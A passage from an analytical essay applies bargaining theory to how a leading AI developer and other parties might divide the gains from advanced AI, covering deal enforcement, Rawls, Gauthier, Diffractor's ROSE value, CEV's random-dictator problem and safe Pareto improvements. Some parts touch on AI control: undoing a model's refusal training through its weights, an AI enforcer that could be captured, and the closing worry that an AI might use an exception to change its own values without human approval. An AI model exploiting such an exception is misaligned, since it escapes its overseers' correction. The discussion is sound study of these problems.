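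The others might also let development continue without a promise if the developer cared enough about them. The more they would be giving up, the more care they need. In the earlier case of a fully independent developer with a capability of 10 and all the bargaining power, the developer needed care of about 0.73 to keep the others at their pre-AI payoff of 0.63. If the first agreement gives them a payoff of 0.8, the required care rises to about 0.83. A moderately caring developer can therefore make halting more likely by giving the others a first agreement that they are afraid to lose.

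### Ways to hold the parties to a deal

A deal can be worth signing even if enforcement is imperfect. If a broken deal only returned the two powers in Forethought's model to an even race, any chance of the deal holding would make it worth signing. If a broken deal would leave the power that kept its word with 1 unit, that power should sign only if it thinks the deal has at least a 54% chance of holding. With linear payoffs, no level of confidence would justify signing.

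Forethought first suggests that both powers grow in step, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win by cheating and each can punish small violations. This requires that each can see what the other has, that no single violation is decisive, and that both care enough about the future. The SALT and START arms control treaties are a precedent, as they relied on satellites and inspections to verify limits on nuclear weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable and had less to gain from breaking the deal.

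The theory of war supports increasing power in small steps. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that itself brings military power. If small concessions cause only small shifts in power, the states never fight, even when one gradually gives up a great deal, but a sudden large shift can lead to war. A state that pulls ahead could also transfer some of its new strength to its rival, as European states sometimes did by letting others make compensating territorial gains. For AI, that might mean handing over chips or sharing a model.

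AI may not advance in small steps, however. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that sudden new abilities and AI that improves itself could shift power unusually fast. He is writing about war between people and AIs, but the same jumps would upset a balance between two states. Forethought also admits that a power could probably amass the decisive technology in secret. Retaliation can't deter a violation that leaves nobody able to retaliate. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again doesn't help them, because whoever trusts the other may not survive the first betrayal.

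Another way to proceed in stages is to agree for a limited period and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign while nobody knew what the continent's resources were worth. But the power that is stronger at the review will demand better terms. Suppose two powers with even odds today expect one of them to have a 90% chance of winning by then. If they will apply the Nash solution at the review, the future division is worth about 3,190 guaranteed units to each now, compared with 5,000 from a permanent even split. The temporary agreement is still far better for both than racing, but the coming review gives each a reason to race for the stronger position before it.

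A power could also try to bind itself. Forethought imagines states handing authority to AI systems that would retaliate against any violation, or that would damage their own state if it broke the deal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use a decisive AI lead to destroy them. Most ordinary signals would not reassure them, because a state that planned to exploit its lead would gladly make the same gestures to avoid an attack in the meantime. Even a sincere government can't guarantee that its successors, or its own leaders once they have overwhelming power, will want the same things.

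Patell and Guest think material penalties are more promising. A state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if it broke the deal. Such a penalty is hard to make large enough. In Forethought's example, each power has only 10 units today, while the winner would gain 5,000 by breaking an even split. If the winner forfeited everything it owns today, that would reduce its gain by just 0.2%. The penalty would have to grow with the power's resources, and the winner might be able to retake the chips by force.

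A state could instead build AI systems that refuse to help it attack its rivals. That would remove the option of cheating, but developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can often cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The systems would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same restriction. The main weakness is verification, because a rival would have to be confident that the AI systems it knows about have this restriction and that the state has no secret systems without it.

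Patell and Guest point out that partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack, particularly if rivals doubt that a decisive lead is possible. In the earlier example of sabotage, a rival expected 5.5 units from an attack. By holding off, it would keep 8 units if the developer kept its promise and only 1 if it didn't. The rival would therefore do better to hold off if it thought the developer was at least 64% likely to keep its promise. The promise might also only need to last until the rival caught up.

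Joint development would address the problem earlier by giving the powers one AI instead of two. Forethought mentions a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib for rival powers to develop frontier AI together, and compares deeper integration to European states merging their trade policies and currencies to make war less thinkable. Joint development would also produce the single system that Critch's two nations were trying to design, but it would end the race only if neither partner kept a project of its own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes halting the most dangerous development instead, notes that all parties would want assurance that nobody was running a secret AI project. A partner that hosts the shared data centres might also be able to seize the joint system and deploy it alone, so the design would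 have to make the AI useless to either partner without the other.

Finally, the two powers could build a third party strong enough to enforce the deal against either of them. Forethought suggests an impartial military controlled by AI systems that both sides design. States have never managed to build such an enforcer, because whoever captured it would control everyone else. Forethought hopes the AI systems could be tamper-proof and easy to check, but that requires solving the control and verification problems that Patell and Guest describe. Mohseni argues that if an AI enforces the rules after the weaker side has lost its leverage, the weaker side depends on that AI's values instead of the developer's. The weaker side would then need to know what the AI would do if the developer offered it a better deal.

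## Choosing a division rule that rewards threats less

A deal that both sides sign and keep may still be unjust. Nash's threat game, for example, rewards a side for being able to hurt the other. Many people think this makes the result unfit as a standard of fairness. The reward also gives every party a reason to develop better ways of doing harm.

### The trumpeter's advantage

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite was the first to use bargaining theory to settle a question of fairness. His *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955) arbitrates between Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, who are neighbours and disturb each other's playing. Under his solution, Matthew plays alone on 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke does.

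Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, traces the difference to the fact that Matthew prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence, so Matthew has less to fear if they fail to agree. If Matthew played the drums and didn't care whether his neighbour played, the same analysis would let him play whenever he liked. Rawls concludes that the analysis goes wrong because it lacks a morally acceptable starting point.

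In this example, the division depends heavily on what the two men would do if talks failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), playing alone is worth 1 to either man. Luke gets 1/2 if only Matthew plays, 1/6 if neither plays and 0 if both play. Matthew gets 2/9 if only Luke plays, 1/9 if both play and 0 if neither plays. If both would play when talks fail, the Nash solution gives Luke about 3 evenings in 43. If both would stay silent, it gives him about 13 in 43, although neither man's preferences have changed.

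Rawls denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice. On his view, people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling claims by force and cunning, so ranking claims by threat advantage fails for the same reason as trial by combat. He instead asks what people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows their own position in society. They would gain nothing by holding out for better terms, because they wouldn't know which terms favoured them.

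In the running example, people behind a veil of ignorance who had an even chance of being on either side, and who valued units linearly, would expect 50 units on average from any efficient division, whether 91–9 or 50–50. They would need some other reason to prefer an equal split, such as caution about ending up on the weaker side.

A more practical reply to Rawls is that the developer will refuse any agreement that gives it less than the 90 units it can get alone. Rawls offers a test of whether terms are just, and he doesn't claim that the strong will accept them. Philosophers who base morality on bargaining want terms that leave every party better off than they would be without an agreement, so that each has a reason to comply. On that view, a rule that ignores what the developer can get alone gives the developer no reason to take part.

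### Starting points that leave out force

David Gauthier tried to combine mutual advantage with a fair starting point in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He divided the gains from agreement by a rule that, for two parties, is the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. To address threats, he set a moral limit on what people may bring to the bargain. They may not count anything they gained by making others worse off than those others would have been without them.

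Suppose the developer held 5 units and the others 45 before the AI existed, and the AI brings the total to 100. After lone deployment, the developer's 90 units would consist of its original 5, the 50 new ones and 35 taken from the others. The conflict would destroy another 2 of the others' units, leaving them with 8. Gauthier's requirement excludes both the 35 units taken and the 2 destroyed. If the developer could produce the 50 new units without the others' help, the starting point is (55, 45), which already adds up to 100 and leaves no surplus to divide.

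A rule that is less generous to the developer starts from the pre-AI holdings, 5 units for the developer and 45 for the others, and treats all 50 new units as a joint gain. Splitting that gain evenly gives the developer 30 units and the others 70. The case for this rule is stronger if the developer could not have built the AI without other people's writing, chips and electricity.

| Starting point | Developer gets | Others get | How often lone deployment must fail for the developer to accept |
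|---|---|---|---|
| Each side does its best, (90, 8) | 91 | 9 | Never |
| No gains from taking, (55, 45) | 55 | 45 | 41% of the time |
| Pre-AI holdings, (5, 45) | 30 | 70 | 71% of the time |

The last column assumes that if someone stops the developer, both sides keep their pre-AI holdings. A developer whose attempt to deploy the AI alone would fail 71% of the time can expect about 30 units from trying, so it has no reason to refuse 30 in an agreement.

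But if the others could stop lone deployment that reliably, they would do well under ordinary bargaining too. The disagreement point would be about (30, 34), and an even split of the surplus would give the developer 48 units and the others 52. Most of the others' 70 units would therefore come from their power to stop the developer, and the fairer starting point would add only 18.

It also isn't obvious how to measure pre-AI holdings. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, the developer needs only half a unit, and the others 4.5, to be as well off as before. Starting from those amounts gives a division of 48 and 52 again, instead of 30 and 70. Both sides could sincerely claim to start from the world before AI and still disagree about 18 units.

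### Letting each side do its best

A more modest reform accepts the developer's strong alternative and excludes only threats that a side would not want to carry out. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer, considers such a rule in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. Diffractor objects that the coco value (the result of Nash's threat game when the parties can pay each other) gives people a reason to invent ever nastier threats. If one party could, at no cost to itself, do something the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the coco value would award the first party $500 for not doing it.

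Diffractor proposes starting from an equilibrium, where each side's fallback is its best response to the other's, so neither would regret its choice if talks sometimes failed. A side that chose to exclude or obstruct would regret it, since its only reason was that it expected the other to give in.

The only equilibrium in the threat table is (90, 8), so the split is 91 and 9, whereas binding threats on both sides would produce 79 and 21. Taking threats out of the calculation leaves the weaker side with 12 fewer units because it had the more valuable threat. People who object to threats in order to protect the weaker side should therefore first check which side has the more valuable threat.

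To get this result, Diffractor has to give up one of the coco value's axioms, that having more options never hurts. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. The same driver does worse with a steering wheel, because the opponent will then demand that they take turns swerving.

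The rule is incomplete when a game has more than one equilibrium. Braithwaite's musicians have two equilibria, one in which only Luke plays and one in which only Matthew does. Both are efficient, so the choice between them settles the whole dispute. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties can act on a shared random signal. Luke and Matthew could toss a coin each evening to decide who plays, and neither would gain by ignoring the result. Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute, but there are usually many of them, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose one.

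Readers of the proposal pointed out that a party could gain by changing its preferences before the talks. If the others hand the decision to a leader who sincerely prefers to obstruct, obstruction becomes an honest best response. The disagreement point is then (60, 3) and the others get 21.5 units, so a rule meant to discourage threats would reward them for choosing a vindictive leader.

One reader suggested using what would actually happen if talks broke down as the baseline for the division. The agreement would then be an improvement on that outcome, but nobody can observe the outcome of a conflict that the parties avoided.

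### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. It replaces each side's threat with the most that it could extract by moving first against an opponent who then simply does what is best for itself. For each of the developer's possible actions *a*, take the largest total the two sides could have once the developer has chosen it, and subtract the most that the others could get for themselves. The largest of these differences is

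*E*₁ = max over *a* of [max(*U*₁ + *U*₂) − max *U*₂],

where *U*₁ is the developer's payoff, *U*₂ is the others', and both inner maximums are over the others' responses to *a*. *E*₂ is the same quantity with the sides reversed. If an agreement can produce a total of *s*, the developer gets *s*/2 + (*E*₁ − *E*₂)/2 and the others get the rest.

In the threat table, if the developer leaves the others alone, the total can reach 98 and the others can get at most 8 for themselves, a difference of 90. If it excludes them, the difference is 89 − 1 = 88, so *E*₁ is the larger difference, 90. The others can extract 98 − 90 = 8 by acquiescing or 63 − 60 = 3 by obstructing, so *E*₂ is the larger amount, 8. The developer therefore gets 50 + 82/2 = 91 units and the others get 9.

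Averaging over who moves first gives the same result. When the developer moves first, it gets 90 units, and the others keep 10 by offering to cooperate fully. When the others move first, they get 8 and the developer gets 92.

Under this rule, a party gains nothing from being able to harm the others at no loss to itself. Suppose the developer gains a button that destroys all 8 of the others' units. Pressing it cuts the possible total from 98 to 90 and what the others could get for themselves from 8 to 0. The difference is still 90, so the split stays at 91 and 9. Under Nash's threat rule, if the others couldn't obstruct, the developer would get 95 units with the button.

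Diffractor derived the rule from a simpler case in which only one side can act and the other can only pay it. Five axioms determine the split in that case:

- Each side gets at least what it can guarantee itself.
- The two sides waste nothing.
- Adding an option that only duplicates existing ones, or a lottery over them, changes nothing.
- The side that acts never gains by losing an option.
- A costless ability to destroy either side's payoff changes nothing.

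Suppose the developer can leave the others alone (90 units for itself, 8 for them), exclude them (88 and 1), or deploy more carefully (86 and 14). Careful deployment wastes nothing and yields 100 units in total. The axioms require a split of 90 and 10, so the developer deploys carefully and the others transfer 4 units to it.

The proof starts with a developer that can only deploy carefully or choose a new option worth exactly (90, 10). It can guarantee itself 90 units, the others are sure of at least 10, and the total is 100, so the split has to be 90 and 10. Next, the developer gains the power to destroy any amount of either side's units. By the last axiom, this doesn't change the split. Giving the developer the option of leaving the others alone now adds nothing, because it could get the same result by choosing (90, 10) and destroying 2 of their units. The option of excluding them adds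 nothing for the same reason. Finally, the developer loses the new option and the power to destroy. It can't gain from losing options, but it can still get 90 by leaving the others alone, so it gets exactly 90. Since the two sides waste nothing, the others get 10.

The developer earns nothing here for saving 2 units that it could have saved by itself. In the threat table, saving those units takes both sides, so the two sides split them equally. The simple case can look harsh, because a baker would get about a cent for a loaf that is already baked and would otherwise be thrown away. The baker has to agree on a price before baking to cover the cost of the ingredients. Likewise, a developer that wants payment for expensive precautions would have to negotiate before taking them.

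The ROSE value and the equilibrium rule both give 91 and 9, but they can differ sharply. Suppose that obstructing a developer that left them alone would give the others 9 units instead of 3, perhaps because they kept electricity for their own use. They would then prefer obstructing to acquiescing by one unit, and the equilibrium would move to (60, 9). Splitting the gains over that equilibrium evenly would give them 24.5 units, while their ROSE value would rise only from 9 to 10. Because their preference for obstruction is so slight, a small concession is enough to dissuade them, however much obstruction would harm the developer.

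### What the ROSE value leaves in place

The ROSE value still rewards a strong alternative. If lone deployment gave the developer 50 units instead of 90 and still left the others 8, the developer's ROSE value would be 71, the same as under an even split of the surplus. The rule doesn't address the objection that 91–9 is wrong because the developer shouldn't be able to take 90 units in the first place.

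Diffractor also doubts how well the ROSE value resists threats. The last axiom covers only harm that a party can do regardless of what its opponent does, but most real threats depend on the opponent's response. Suppose the others build a system that automatically obstructs the developer unless the developer hands over 30 units. The developer would end up with 60 units whether or not it complied, but the total would stay at 98 if it did. The others could then extract 98 − 60 = 38 units, and their ROSE value would rise from 9 to 24. That is more than the 21.5 they would get under Nash's rule if they alone could make binding threats.

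The developer could use the same trick. If it could destroy the others' 8 units without losing anything itself unless they handed them over, it would get 95 units. A far worse threat would still get it only 95, because its gain depends on what it could obtain by the threat, not on how much the threat would hurt. Under Nash's rule, a terrible enough threat could get the developer everything.

An axiom that excludes conditional threats is hard to write, because "we will obstruct you unless you pay" has nearly the same form as "we will help you if you pay". Diffractor later reported finding a different rule that provably avoids the problem, but said much of it remained to be worked out.

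With linear payoffs and payments between the parties, each side has a single ROSE value. Without these conditions, a bargaining problem can have several ROSE points, and each side will argue for the one it prefers. Diffractor suggests treating that argument as a new bargaining problem and repeating the process, so that each round leaves less to dispute. Diffractor hasn't proved that this works, and a stubborn party might risk everything over even a small remaining disagreement.

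A first attempt to extend the rule to more than two parties treated coalitions as single players. It gave some parties less than they could have secured alone, so they would have refused to take part. The final version fixes this by averaging over every order in which the parties could move. Diffractor has not shown that this version always has a solution when the parties can't pay each other.

### A random dictator as the starting point

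Bargaining could instead start from a lottery. If a coin toss decided whether the developer or the others controlled all 100 units, each side could expect 50 on average, regardless of what either could do alone. The developer would reject this starting point too, unless someone could stop it from deploying the AI alone. Even if everyone accepted the lottery, it can favour some people for a bad reason.

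The problem came up in a debate about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what to do with a superintelligence that people know how to align. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as doing what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, to the extent that most of them would agree. To handle disagreements, the page refers to Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which delegates for each view bargain with one another. A minority with strong feelings could then win on the issue it cares about most. For example, people who strongly opposed cruelty to animals could probably prevent it, because few others would care much about allowing it.

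In Bostrom's original version, the delegates negotiate as if a random one of them would become dictator should they fail to agree. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives great influence to people who sincerely want to hurt others. Suppose that 99% of people want a good future, which is worth 1 to each of them, and that 1% want to make everyone else suffer, which their victims value at −100. For someone in the majority, the lottery is worth

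0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

An empty future, worth 0, would be slightly better. The majority would therefore let the 1% use all the resources as they pleased, as long as they didn't hurt anyone. If the suffering were only 10 times as bad as the good future is good, the lottery would be worth 0.89, and the 1% could still demand up to 11% of the resources.

In Cederborg's example, a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else deserves the worst possible punishment. The other delegates agree to a certain but milder punishment to remove the small chance of the worst one, and the milder one can still be horrific. A rule that excludes insincere threats doesn't prevent this, because the fanatics aren't bluffing.

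In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this criticism is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He also thought that people at today's level of intelligence probably shouldn't attempt it, even with a long time to deliberate.

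Cederborg suggests giving people a say in which wishes about them the AI counts. For example, the AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless the preference reflected concern for his well-being or he approved of counting it. The majority would then have nothing to fear from the fanatics' delegates. But the designers would have to decide in advance which wishes count, and people who disagreed with that decision might refuse to accept the AI. Some readers thought true fanatics are too rare to matter, or would change their minds on reflection. Cederborg replies that in any population, the parliament would give the most extra influence to whoever was most determined to hurt others.

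Diffractor also finds that every ROSE point is at least as good for both sides as a random dictator. But that comparison assumes the loser of the draw can still take its disagreement payoff. In the running example, the toss is then between (92, 8) and (90, 10) instead of (100, 0) and (0, 100). People governed by an all-powerful AI would have no such fallback, so a lottery over the AI's goals is dangerous unless its rules limit what the winner can do to everyone else.

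### Making failure less costly

If the parties can't agree on a fair rule, they may still be able to reduce the damage when bargaining fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies safe Pareto improvements, which change how parties bargain so that all of them are better off, whatever their original strategies were. The parties make the same demands as before but replace the conflict that would follow incompatible demands with something less destructive.

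The parties could agree, for example, to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies, is a historical precedent. A party could also give its AI negotiator a surrogate goal, something harmless that the AI cares about slightly more than the party's real interests. An opponent would then threaten the surrogate goal. The AI would make about the same concessions as before, but carrying out the threat would do little real harm.

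In the earlier clash of commitments, the developer demanded 93.5 units and ended up with 58, while the others demanded 21 and got 0. Under a proposal that DiGiovanni and colleagues published in 2024, neither side would do worse than if it had given in completely. The developer would get at least 79 units and the others at least 6.5, with another 14.5 to divide. Both would gain a great deal without having to agree on what is fair.

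This doesn't make the terms fairer, because a party that would have got 9 units from a successful negotiation still gets 9. That makes the idea easier for a developer to accept than a new starting point, since the developer gives up nothing it could have won.

However, making a clash less harmful to the others can encourage them to make riskier demands. If a clash would leave them with nothing, threatening is worthwhile for them as long as the chance of a clash is below about 57%. If it would leave them with 6.5 units, threatening is worthwhile up to about 83%. The developer might therefore refuse to take part unless it could verify that the others would make the same demands if it refused.

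Even that condition may be too weak. The others might demand 60 units whether or not the developer takes part, but only because they expected it to take part when they set their demand. If they had known it would refuse, they might have asked for 50. Researchers disagree about whether the condition should also cover this case. The parties might also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, and would then have to bargain over which one to use.

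Timing could be another obstacle, because a surrogate goal may work only if a party adopts it before making any other commitments. A negotiator that already has the goal has a reason to keep its demands down, since it cares about the threats they provoke, whereas one that sets its demands before adopting the goal has no stake in those threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident. A developer might sensibly forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, but if a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The organisation suggests allowing the AI to adopt one when it can't reach any human, though a developer would have to be sure that the AI couldn't use this exception to change its values for other reasons.
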